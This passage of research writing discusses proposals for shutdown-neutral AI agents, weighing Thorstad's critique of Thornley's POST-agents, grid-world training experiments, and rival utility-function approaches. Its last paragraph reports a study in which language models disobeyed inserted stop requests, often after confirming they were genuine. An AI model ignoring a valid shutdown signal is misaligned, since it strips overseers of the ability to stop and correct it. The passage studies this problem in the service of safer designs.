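Thorstad argues that the second measure misses a drawback of neutrality. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent collects 100 and a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. Thornley had anticipated this kind of comparison. The tax dodger's reasoning fails because he would much rather stay out of jail, whereas a POST-agent has no preference between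 a short trajectory and a long one. This is a defense of the agent's consistency, but the user still gets fewer coins on average. The loss is limited to choices about when shutdown happens, since the agent can still take care not to break down or get hit by a car.

These experiments test whether training can make an agent choose randomly between lengths when it controls the length directly. They don't test the step from there to choices under uncertainty, which the argument for neutrality depends on. The grid worlds that Thorstad describes also don't include a bookmaker, a helper, or a person who presses a button for a reason. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether an agent can learn to use do(...), or whether causal indifference would work better. They do give Thornley's route an advantage over the proposals by Armstrong and Holtman, which specify a utility function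 but no method of training an agent to have it. Hudson's transformed reward shares that advantage, because small simulated agents also learned it.

Neutrality also does not guarantee that the agent obeys once the signal arrives. Thornley's theorems assume that a press shuts the agent down immediately, and a POST-agent's preferences concern only when that happens. Current language models sometimes disobey after receiving the signal. When Biyani and colleagues, who include Thornley, inserted stop requests into recorded sessions with software developers, 60.8% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. Causal indifference covers obedience through its U_S term, but a POST-agent would need a shutdown mechanism that works without its cooperation, or separate training to stop when told.
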